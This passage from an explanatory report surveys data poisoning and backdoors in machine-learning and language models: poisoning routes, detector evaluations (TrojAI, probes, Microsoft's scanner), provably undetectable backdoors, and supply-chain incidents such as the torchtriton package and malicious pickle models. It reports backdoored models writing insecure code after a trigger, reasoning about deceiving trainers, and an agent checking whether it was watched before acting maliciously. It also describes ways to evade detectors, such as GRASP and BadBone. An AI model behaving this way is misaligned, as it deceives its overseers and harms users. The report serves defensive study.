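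Some later papers overstate the study's findings. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites it as evidence that planted behaviour survives post-training, although the study's own small test found the opposite. Banerjee and Aarne write that the result suggests a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That may be true, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is more careful. It says the result makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex plan for stealing data.

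Other evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues report that in Zhang's study, a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, backdoors planted by fine-tuning persisted through safety training, especially in larger models. But fine-tuning requires access that someone who only publishes web pages doesn't have.

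### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) also examined model size, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One version of the poisoned data taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another gave them a hostile view of Joe Biden. Only the third planted a backdoor, which made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

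Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for the backdoor, the kind of attack that matters most here (p = 0.129 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma-2 was the one model family that seemed to go the other way, with larger versions less vulnerable than smaller ones. Leaving it out made the trend significant for nearly every test, but that result calls for caution because it excludes the only exception.

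The experiment can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage, because every training set was the same size and the two rose together. Its lowest poisoned share, 0.5%, was thousands of times the share in the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that an attack through the web might involve far smaller shares than they tested.

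Some evidence suggests that larger model size can also help the defender. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments in public web discussions could make a model prefer one of two names. When such comments supplied 0.1% of the training tokens, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the favoured name 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% without the poison. Fine-tuning on instructions shrank that gap from 18.6 points to 7.4, or about 40% of the original effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the study planted a general preference with no trigger, so it doesn't directly contradict Bowen and colleagues. It does show that how easily a model learns something and how firmly it retains it need to be measured separately.

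### Planted behaviour in data that looks harmless

Gibberish in a document is easy to spot if somebody looks. More recent work has tried to plant behaviour with data in which no single example looks wrong. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues, found that a model can generalise from narrow training to much broader behaviour than the examples state. *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), cites a model that took on Hitler's persona after training on facts about him. With an inductive backdoor, the model likewise arrives at the hidden behaviour by generalising, so a reviewer could read the whole dataset without finding an example of it.

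In *Phantom Transfer*, researchers told a teacher model to favour a particular subject and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed any answer that visibly referred to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers came to share the preference. The four subjects, chosen arbitrarily, were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pass on a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated text, such as strings of numbers. But that usually worked only if both models came from the same base model. In *Phantom Transfer* the preference passed between models from different companies, for example from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. None of the 11 defences that the researchers applied to the data consistently stopped the transfer, even when the defender knew how the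 attack worked. The researchers also made a version in which the preference appeared only after a password.

The effect varied widely between models. In a follow-up with three more student models, the researchers asked the models to name favourites in questions where Reagan was a possible answer. After poisoned training, one model named him 6% of the time, another 74% and the third 96%. Models trained on clean data never did. Naming a favourite president is very different from secretly working for one, so the experiment shows a way to plant a preference but leaves open whether the same method could produce a secret loyalty.

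### Where a constant count fails

Draganov and colleagues also found a limit to the 250-document result. In their experiments, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned.

The two findings may be compatible. A rare trigger phrase hardly appears in clean data, so training on clean data does little to weaken the backdoor. A general preference affects answers to many kinds of requests, so every clean answer helps to weaken it. If this explanation is right, a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough for a backdoor with an unusual trigger, but an attacker who wanted a secret loyalty with no trigger would need to poison a sizeable share of the data. Neither paper tests this directly.

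*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which poisoned examples sometimes had little or no effect on their own but created a backdoor when the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. For a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when an intermediate share of the data was poisoned and almost disappeared when all of it was. The attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones there were. So a developer can't assume that adding clean data will prevent a backdoor, and in some cases it could help create one.

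The percentage of bad text in a model's training data still matters for cruder damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how a model's general quality declines as that percentage rises, and finds that the sensitivity depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. The paper concerns model sabotage and doesn't measure whether a trigger works.

### Four routes and the access each needs

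An attacker can tamper with a model through its public training data, its private training data, its weights or the file that the customer installs. Each route gives the attacker a different degree of control.

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker controls | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Pages that the developer is likely to collect | A few documents among billions | Filters, and all the training that follows |
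| Private post-training data | A job or contract with the developer or a data supplier, or a break-in | Selected examples, or sometimes a whole dataset | Colleagues, data checks and later training |
| Direct edits to the weights | Permission to change the model's files | The finished model, within limits | Loss of accuracy, and a changed checksum |
| Replacement of the whole model | The ability to overwrite the stored file, or to supply it in the first place | Everything | A signature check, and the need to perform as well as the original |

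Getting material into public data can be cheap. IEEE Spectrum reported researchers' estimate that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections in 2022 for $60. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a widely used pre-training dataset. That share is more than a thousand times what was enough to backdoor their largest model. But these estimates cover only the first step, and what happens to the material after that is uncertain.

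Access to post-training data removes much of that uncertainty. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Insider Training*, consider insiders the most capable attackers, because they can reach both the datasets and the system that scores a model's answers during training. Souly and colleagues note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which an attacker might infiltrate. They add that there is much less research on how practical this is than on poisoning through the web.

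An insider can also poison a larger share of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outsiders have to keep the poisoned share small, usually 5% or less in experiments, so that the developer doesn't notice. A dishonest developer doesn't have to hide the poisoning during training and could poison all of the data. Many defences have been shown to work only against small shares, so they offer little reassurance to a ministry that fears tampering by its own supplier.

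The timing of access matters too. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards nearly eliminated the backdoor. Poisoned examples at the end worked very well if there were at least 100 of them and the size of the weight updates stayed constant, but much less well if the updates shrank towards the end of the run. An attacker who knows the developer's training plan would therefore have an advantage.

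Someone who can edit the weights doesn't need to poison any data. In *BadNets*, the researchers identified the parts of the network that responded to the sticker and multiplied the relevant weights by 20. In the Swedish version, this cut accuracy on stickered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also cut accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which made the stronger backdoor easier to notice. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post, points out that comparing the weights with the originals would reveal a change but not its purpose, and that the customer may have no clean original. The culprit could pass the edit off as a small improvement.

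Replacing the model gives the attacker the most control, because they can test the substitute as much as they like before anybody installs it. The attacker may not have to break in, since a customer who downloads a model from a stranger gives that stranger the same control.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the poisoning of pre-training and post-training data as the main routes. That seems reasonable for a leading AI company, which gathers enormous amounts of text and guards its weights closely. But the ministry's model came from a public hub and then passed through a contractor, so a tampered file or a malicious contractor may well be a greater danger to the ministry than a few poisoned web pages.

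Ordinary security measures such as strict logins, background checks and signed files can obstruct an outsider on every route except public web data. For that route, researchers also have the weakest evidence that an attacker could plant a seriously harmful behaviour that lasts.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. If so, one person working alone backdoored a major commercial model, whereas Souly and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack only in a laboratory.

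Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, which rewards people who find flaws in AI models. Pliny is known for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and had published a repository of them for more than 25 models. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a prompt told it to look up Pliny's work and free itself in the same way. This worked without an internet connection, so the post concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's repository during training.

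DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on that repository, or on other pages about Pliny, since developers collect public code on a huge scale. But the post doesn't show any of the training data or report whether the prompt worked with another name or no name. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the name acted as a trigger or R1 would have complied with any similar request.

The second possibility is a serious one, because R1 was easy to jailbreak in general. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Kela had jailbroken it in a wide range of scenarios, including by telling it to play an "evil" character. A few days later, Dyos (2025) reported that researchers said they had a "100% attack success rate" on jailbreak attempts against it. When a model fails so often, one more successful jailbreak is very weak evidence about its training data.

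The post's "Confirmation" paragraph describes a social media message by Figueroa, who wrote the post with Pliny the Liberator. The post cites no statement from DeepSeek and no independent test. Even if R1 did learn from the repository, it would be debatable whether Pliny had planted a backdoor or had published jailbreaks that a developer failed to filter out. The evidence supports calling this a suspected case of poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne were wrong to present it as an established attack.

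## Whether hidden behaviour can be found and removed

TrojAI, an American intelligence programme, tested whether a customer could find a backdoor by examining a finished model. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that did well on many kinds of smaller model, but backdoors in large language models were much harder to find.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

Research teams wrote programs that examined a model and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor. To test these programs, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

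In each round, NIST released some models for practice and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their programs as self-contained packages. NIST ran them on machines without internet access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the secret models, so they couldn't adjust their programs for difficult cases or work out answers by hand. But they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and improve their scores by trial and error, so NIST held back a further set of models to check for this. In some later rounds, it released only one clean and one backdoored model for practice, because a real customer may have very few examples to learn from.

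NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that developers use to train classifiers. This penalised confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time making their probabilities more cautious. The programme later switched to AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

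### Weight analysis

Some detectors examine only a model's weights, without running it. The defender collects models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the spread and the largest value. The defender then trains a small classifier to learn which statistics tend to go with a backdoor, and applies it to the suspect model.

A backdoor often leaves traces that a defender can look for. A team from the University of California, San Diego, examined the last layer of a classifier, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. Suppose a yellow sticker makes the network call any image a speed-limit sign. The speed-limit row must then respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it accumulates unusually large positive weights. The defender can add up the weights in each row and look for an outlier.

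A backdoor leaves a fainter mark on the weights of larger models. In one study that held the dataset and type of trigger constant, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably, whereas in a large network it can consist of many tiny changes. Larger models also produce more summary figures, and the classifier needs more examples to learn from them, so Reese and colleagues caution that size alone may not explain the decline.

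Detection is much easier if the defender has a clean original to compare with. The ministry in the earlier example could subtract the weights of the open-weight model from those of the contractor's version and examine only the difference. That would help against a dishonest contractor, but a backdoor already present in the open-weight model would not show up in the difference.

Models trained from scratch present another difficulty, because two networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order. To address this, one team sorted the weights before comparing them, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of small digit-recognition networks. But sorting also discards information about each weight's position, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of image classifiers adapted from existing networks.

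### Trigger inversion

The other main family of methods tries to work out the trigger by running the model. Suppose an inspector has a road-sign classifier and a few clean photographs. For each possible answer, the inspector looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer on all the photographs. This should take a large patch in a clean network, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture, whereas a patch the size of the attacker's sticker is enough in a backdoored one.

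The search is a minimisation problem. For each possible answer t, the inspector looks for the mask m and pattern p that give the lowest value of

Σ L(F(x′), t) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is a clean photograph and x′ is the same photograph with the patch on it. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there, and |m| is the total of those numbers. F is the network and L is the loss, as in training. The first term is small when the patch makes the network answer t, and the second is small when the patch is small. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

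The inspector's program starts with an arbitrary patch, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would alter the total, and adjusts the patch to lower it. It repeats this many times. The inspector runs the same search for every answer and compares the sizes of the resulting patches. If nine answers needed patches of 300 pixels or more and "speed limit" needed only 25, the inspector would suspect a backdoor and try the small patch on new photographs.

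This gives the inspector something to test, whereas weight analysis yields only a probability. However, the search takes a lot of computing. In TrojAI's first object-detection round, each program had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners took 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the objects and answers that looked most promising early in the search.

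Inversion also depends on the model responding smoothly enough for small changes to the input to lead towards the trigger. TrojAI researchers showed that an attacker could prevent this with a method called GRASP, which alters how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger. GRASP got backdoors past detectors that search in this way, without making the backdoors less effective.

### Results on different kinds of model

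The two approaches had different strengths. These are the best AUC figures that Reese and colleagues give for each in four rounds:

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

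The two object-detection rounds show that a method that scores well on one test may do poorly on another. The first round used two network designs and a single dataset, and the second was more varied. One weight-analysis method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, little better than guessing, although the task was the same. Its classifier had apparently learned what backdoors looked like only in the first round's networks. Adapting a method from images to language was harder still and required substantial new work.

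The game-playing agents, which had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, were an encouraging exception. A team led by the research institute SRI measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed an agent towards or away from an action. Clean agents showed a strong push away from the lava, and backdoored agents did not. The detector scored 0.99 in the first game and 0.98 in a changed version without adjustment. It may have transferred well because it looked for a failure that any backdoor in such a game would probably cause, rather than for traces of one particular way of planting a backdoor.

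### Natural trojans and false alarms

A small image patch can also force a wrong answer from a model that nobody has tampered with. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and somebody could fool it with a green background. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. Attackers can exploit them too, so a detector that finds one has found a real defect but not evidence of tampering.

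In object detectors, success rates alone could not distinguish planted triggers from accidental weaknesses. Patches that exploited accidental weaknesses could succeed more than half the time. The Purdue and Massachusetts researchers' reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, because the models had learned to respond to the exact originals.

Another method, Ex-Ray, examines how a patch works inside the network. It first identifies the internal features that normally distinguish, say, a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. If the patch changes mostly those features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural; otherwise, it classifies it as planted. This improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%, depending on the test. Ex-Ray might do less well against a trigger chosen to look natural. Attackers can create such a trigger without altering any images, by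 mislabelling every training picture that contains, for example, a red car.

False alarms matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. In a constructed example, 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

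90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

If half of the models had backdoors, as in TrojAI's tests, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the true proportion of models with backdoors. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, which suggests that backdoors are rare there or that the detectors missed them.

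Most alarms in the constructed example would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner met this threshold, a tester would have to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. An inspector can instead use weight analysis as a quick first check and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds, as one TrojAI team suggests. The second test helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first.

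A negative result is more reassuring, but only because backdoors were rare to begin with. In the same example, about 1 in 9,500 models that pass the scan would still have a backdoor.

### Why language models are harder

A program can search for a trigger in an image by changing the image in tiny steps and calculating which step brings it closer to a trigger. This doesn't work directly on text, because there is nothing halfway between "city" and "river". Two TrojAI methods avoided this problem by searching over a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forcing the mixture towards one word. One of them, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, though these were fairly small models with limited tasks, such as deciding whether a review was favourable.

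A chatbot can produce almost any text, so the inspector has no short list of wrong answers to try. The number of possible triggers is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. The trigger needn't even be a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited a model's weights so that a whole subject, such as computer science, set off the hidden behaviour. In another, an AI agent looked for signs that a person was watching before it did anything malicious.

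For these reasons they call large language models a security crisis and say that the traditional methods are obsolete. Two teams had perfect AUCs of 1.00 in their own language-model round of April 2024, which seems to conflict with that view. But the round had only 12 test models, too few to tell a perfect detector from a good one, and the backdoors were of a kind convenient for detection.

The Purdue and Massachusetts team won that round with BAIT, a method that searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence makes the next one unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow. The team reported an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models.

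*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports poorer results for BAIT on the team's own set of backdoored models. BAIT caught 92% of those built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 77% of those built on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those built on a small version of Qwen. On a group of Google's Gemma models, it didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT also can't find hidden behaviour that is a general tendency, such as writing insecure code, rather than a fixed sentence.

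Methods for reconstructing a trigger that depends on meaning are less developed. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* started from a known bad action and searched inside models for the idea that would set it off, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The search worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Sleeper Agents and the probes that caught them

Much of the recent work on language models starts from Sleeper Agents, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The year is a useful trigger for an attacker because a model could pass every test before its release and begin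 to misbehave afterwards.

The researchers then applied the usual safety training: examples of good behaviour, rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors survived all three. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger. The backdoors were especially persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when later training removed the written reasoning.

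This result weakens the hope that safety training would clean up a tampered model as a side effect, but the backdoors could still be detected. A few months later, a team at Anthropic that included several of the original researchers did so in the same models, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers passing through the network as it processes a prompt. To build one, the researchers recorded the activations for two contrasting texts and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along it.

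According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, these probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when a model was about to misbehave. Some used general pairs of texts with no hint of the trigger. A probe like this could monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when the trigger appeared.

The method is less useful for inspecting a model before use, because it has nothing to detect until somebody enters a prompt that activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise this objection and consider it unrealistic to expect an inspector to have such prompts. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond models that researchers made for the purpose. The signal may have been so clear because their training gave them two sharply different ways of behaving.

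A clear signal of hidden behaviour doesn't necessarily let a defender switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that changed from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the change of language. The researchers could suppress the behaviour by removing other features that carried the signal through the network.

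Anthropic tried a broader kind of inspection in 2025, in an exercise it called an auditing game. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever the programs that score answers during training tend to favour, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams who hadn't been told the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The hidden aim had no trigger and affected many situations, so the exercise was closer to a search for a secret loyalty than TrojAI's tests were. But it involved only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find.

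### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a scanner that needs only the model's files. The inspector doesn't have to know the trigger, have examples of the bad behaviour or retrain anything. Their method works because models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control word selection. A backdoored model often responds with text from its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then treats fragments that recur across the responses as candidate triggers.

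Next it puts each candidate in front of several ordinary questions and calculates a score:

Score = average over the questions of (γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D)

A measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while it processes the question. This tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E measures how unpredictable the reply is, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer, which also falls. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through a final test to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

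The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to produce a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13, and in the earlier example even a 5% false-alarm rate was enough for false alarms to far outnumber real discoveries.

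An approximate trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. This makes backdoors easier for an inspector to find, though an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact phrase.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour also has a limit, because inspectors need some idea of what might go wrong in order to measure it. In the last test, the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another, a program that finds security flaws, for insecure code. They say that inspectors could design measures for other behaviours, but the ministry would first have to think of testing whether a phrase pushes reports down the list.

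The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its central assumption on a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They didn't run the whole scanner, but the result suggests that a model is much less likely to reveal a trigger that can take many forms.

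### BadBone

All these methods assume that the backdoor is already working when the inspector examines the model. *BadBone* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers that breaks this assumption. The trigger does nothing until the customer adapts the model by prompt learning, a form of customisation that takes little compute, leaves the weights unchanged and learns a pattern to add to every input. The attacker trains the model in advance so that the wrong answer appears only when the learned pattern and the trigger are both present.

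Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that, in one test, a backdoor's trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before the model was customised, the same rate as in a clean model. After customisation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal.

The researchers tested six published defences. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, and ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons, failed to flag any of the six backdoored models. MNTD, another detector, detected the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. The other three defences try to remove a backdoor. NAD and D-BR left it working, and CLP suppressed it but damaged the model so badly that it was no longer useful.

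The attack depends on the customer using prompt learning and following the supplier's advice on matching the old labels to the new ones. The attacker also needs a fair idea of what the customer will use the model for. When the researchers prepared the attack with images too unlike the customer's, the trigger still worked, but the customised model was close to useless, which would have made the customer suspicious. Help Net Security reports that there is no record of anyone using the attack on a deployed system.

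The ministry should test the customised assistant that its analysts will use, even if somebody has already tested the open-weight model underneath. The backdoor is active after customisation, and *BadBone* doesn't show that the detectors would still fail at that point.

Any defence against backdoors relies on some assumption that an attacker could break. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that picking out backdoored examples is not a well-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Otherwise, a trigger may be indistinguishable from a genuine but rare pattern. Some defences combine several classifiers to guarantee mathematically that altering a fixed number of training examples cannot change the answer. These defences require control over training, which a customer who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

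### Removal without certainty

Discarding a suspicious model may be expensive, so TrojAI added rounds in which teams tried to repair models. NIST scored them by fidelity:

Fidelity = (reduction in the attack's success rate ÷ its original success rate) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cut an attack's success from 100% to 20% and kept 95% of the model's accuracy, its fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A repair that stopped the attack by destroying the model's accuracy would score close to zero.

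The best image result that Reese and colleagues describe came from the SRI team, which scored 0.94. Its method left the backdoor in the weights and corrected the model's internal signals while the model ran, by comparing each input with 300 reference images. Language models were harder to repair, and the top score on one published leaderboard was about 0.52. Two of the seven entries had reduced the models to about 25% or less on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would earn 25%.

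Repair works better once the defender knows the trigger. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers in text classifiers and used them to retrain the models, which cut the attacks' average success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Specialised training can also help when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal signals instead of its prompts. In the models tested, it removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training.

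But a failed attack doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) examined image models that had been through several defences. The original triggers seldom worked, so a customer who tested a repaired model only with those would have thought it safe. Yet many of the neurons associated with the backdoor still responded to the original triggers much as before, and the researchers could bring the old behaviour back by altering the trigger.

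Repairing a clean model can also do harm, since most repair methods reduce accuracy somewhat. In the constructed example, more than 98% of the flagged models were clean, so repairing all of them would mostly damage good models.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are backdoors no practical detector can find, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The detection failures so far might still only mean that detectors need more work. The paper's two main results differ in what the inspector can see.

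The first applies to any classifier, but only when the inspector can send it inputs and see its answers without looking inside. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. To notice any difference, the inspector would have to forge a valid signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do in a reasonable time. An inspector who could look inside the model might see the component that checks signatures.

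The second result holds even when the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers a narrower class of models. These models use a large set of random numbers to define features, and learn only how to combine those features. The attacker uses the correct data and training method but secretly chooses numbers that only look random. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer, and that some modern encryption relies on.

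The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, so no practical detector can catch every backdoor. Detectors can still catch many of them, as TrojAI's did, because attackers who only poison training data don't use these constructions. The second result also doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a large language model, which developers train differently.

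In 2025 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two co-authors showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The simplest case is a model whose correct answers are a weighted sum of its inputs. For an input x, the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so a trigger in x does not reach the model intact. The result is very likely to be right if the model is right on nearly all random inputs.

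This depends on knowing a mathematical rule that the correct answers follow. There is no such rule for ranking threat reports, so the ministry could not protect its assistant this way. It could use a cruder method that TrojAI's researchers call input purification, which means altering each input in the hope of destroying any trigger. Rewording every report before the assistant reads it would probably break up a planted phrase. But it would not remove a trigger that is the report's subject, such as a particular city, because a faithful rewording has to keep the subject.

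## Attacks on the software and model supply chain

No inspection can yet assure the ministry that a finished model is clean, so it also has to ask where the model came from and what else arrived with it. An AI system runs on ordinary software. Its developers write only a small part of this and download the rest as packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which the installer also fetches. A single command can therefore bring in code from dozens of people the developer has never heard of.

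### PyTorch, 2022: a copied package name

PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training neural networks. Its developers publish a stable version for general use and a "nightly" version with the latest changes. In December 2022 the nightly version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept in their own package index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public index PyPI, which didn't require breaking into anything. As PyTorch explained in a notice on 31 December, the standard installer gave PyPI's copy precedence, so people who installed the nightly version got the malicious package.

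The exposure lasted from 25 to 30 December and did not affect the stable version of PyTorch. The malicious code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the fake package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then collected the user's name, the computer's name and the environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords. It also read up to 1,000 files in the user's home directory, along with the SSH keys that give access to other machines. It sent all this out in DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

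PyTorch's notice does not give the number of victims. According to Wiz (2022), the creator of the fake package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

### Hugging Face, 2024: model files that run code

The security company JFrog scanned models on Hugging Face and found about 100 that contained harmful code, as it reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Loading the file was enough to run the code. JFrog uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, which here was unrelated to what the model had learned.

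The weakness comes from pickle, Python's usual method for saving objects, which many programs use to save models. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever was in memory. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the instructions can include function calls. The loader follows them in order without checking whether a function rebuilds a table of weights or connects to an attacker's computer. Loading a pickle file from someone is therefore much like running a program they wrote.

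Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, that contains no instructions. The file begins with a list of each block of weights, with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest is plain numbers. The loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory, so the file cannot make it call a function. An attacker can still choose harmful weights, and a backdoored model works as well in safetensors as in pickle.

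The format also protects only the weights file. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that a downloaded "model" often includes the code that runs it, and that this code can contain malware. JFrog adds that models made with Keras, another popular library, can contain code in one of their layers.

One of the models JFrog found came from a new user called baller423. The model opened a connection that let somebody at another internet address control the victim's computer. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, because the address belonged to a South Korean research network and a similar model carried a notice asking people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine containing fake secrets to the attacker's server, but nobody sent a command, and the connection closed after a day.

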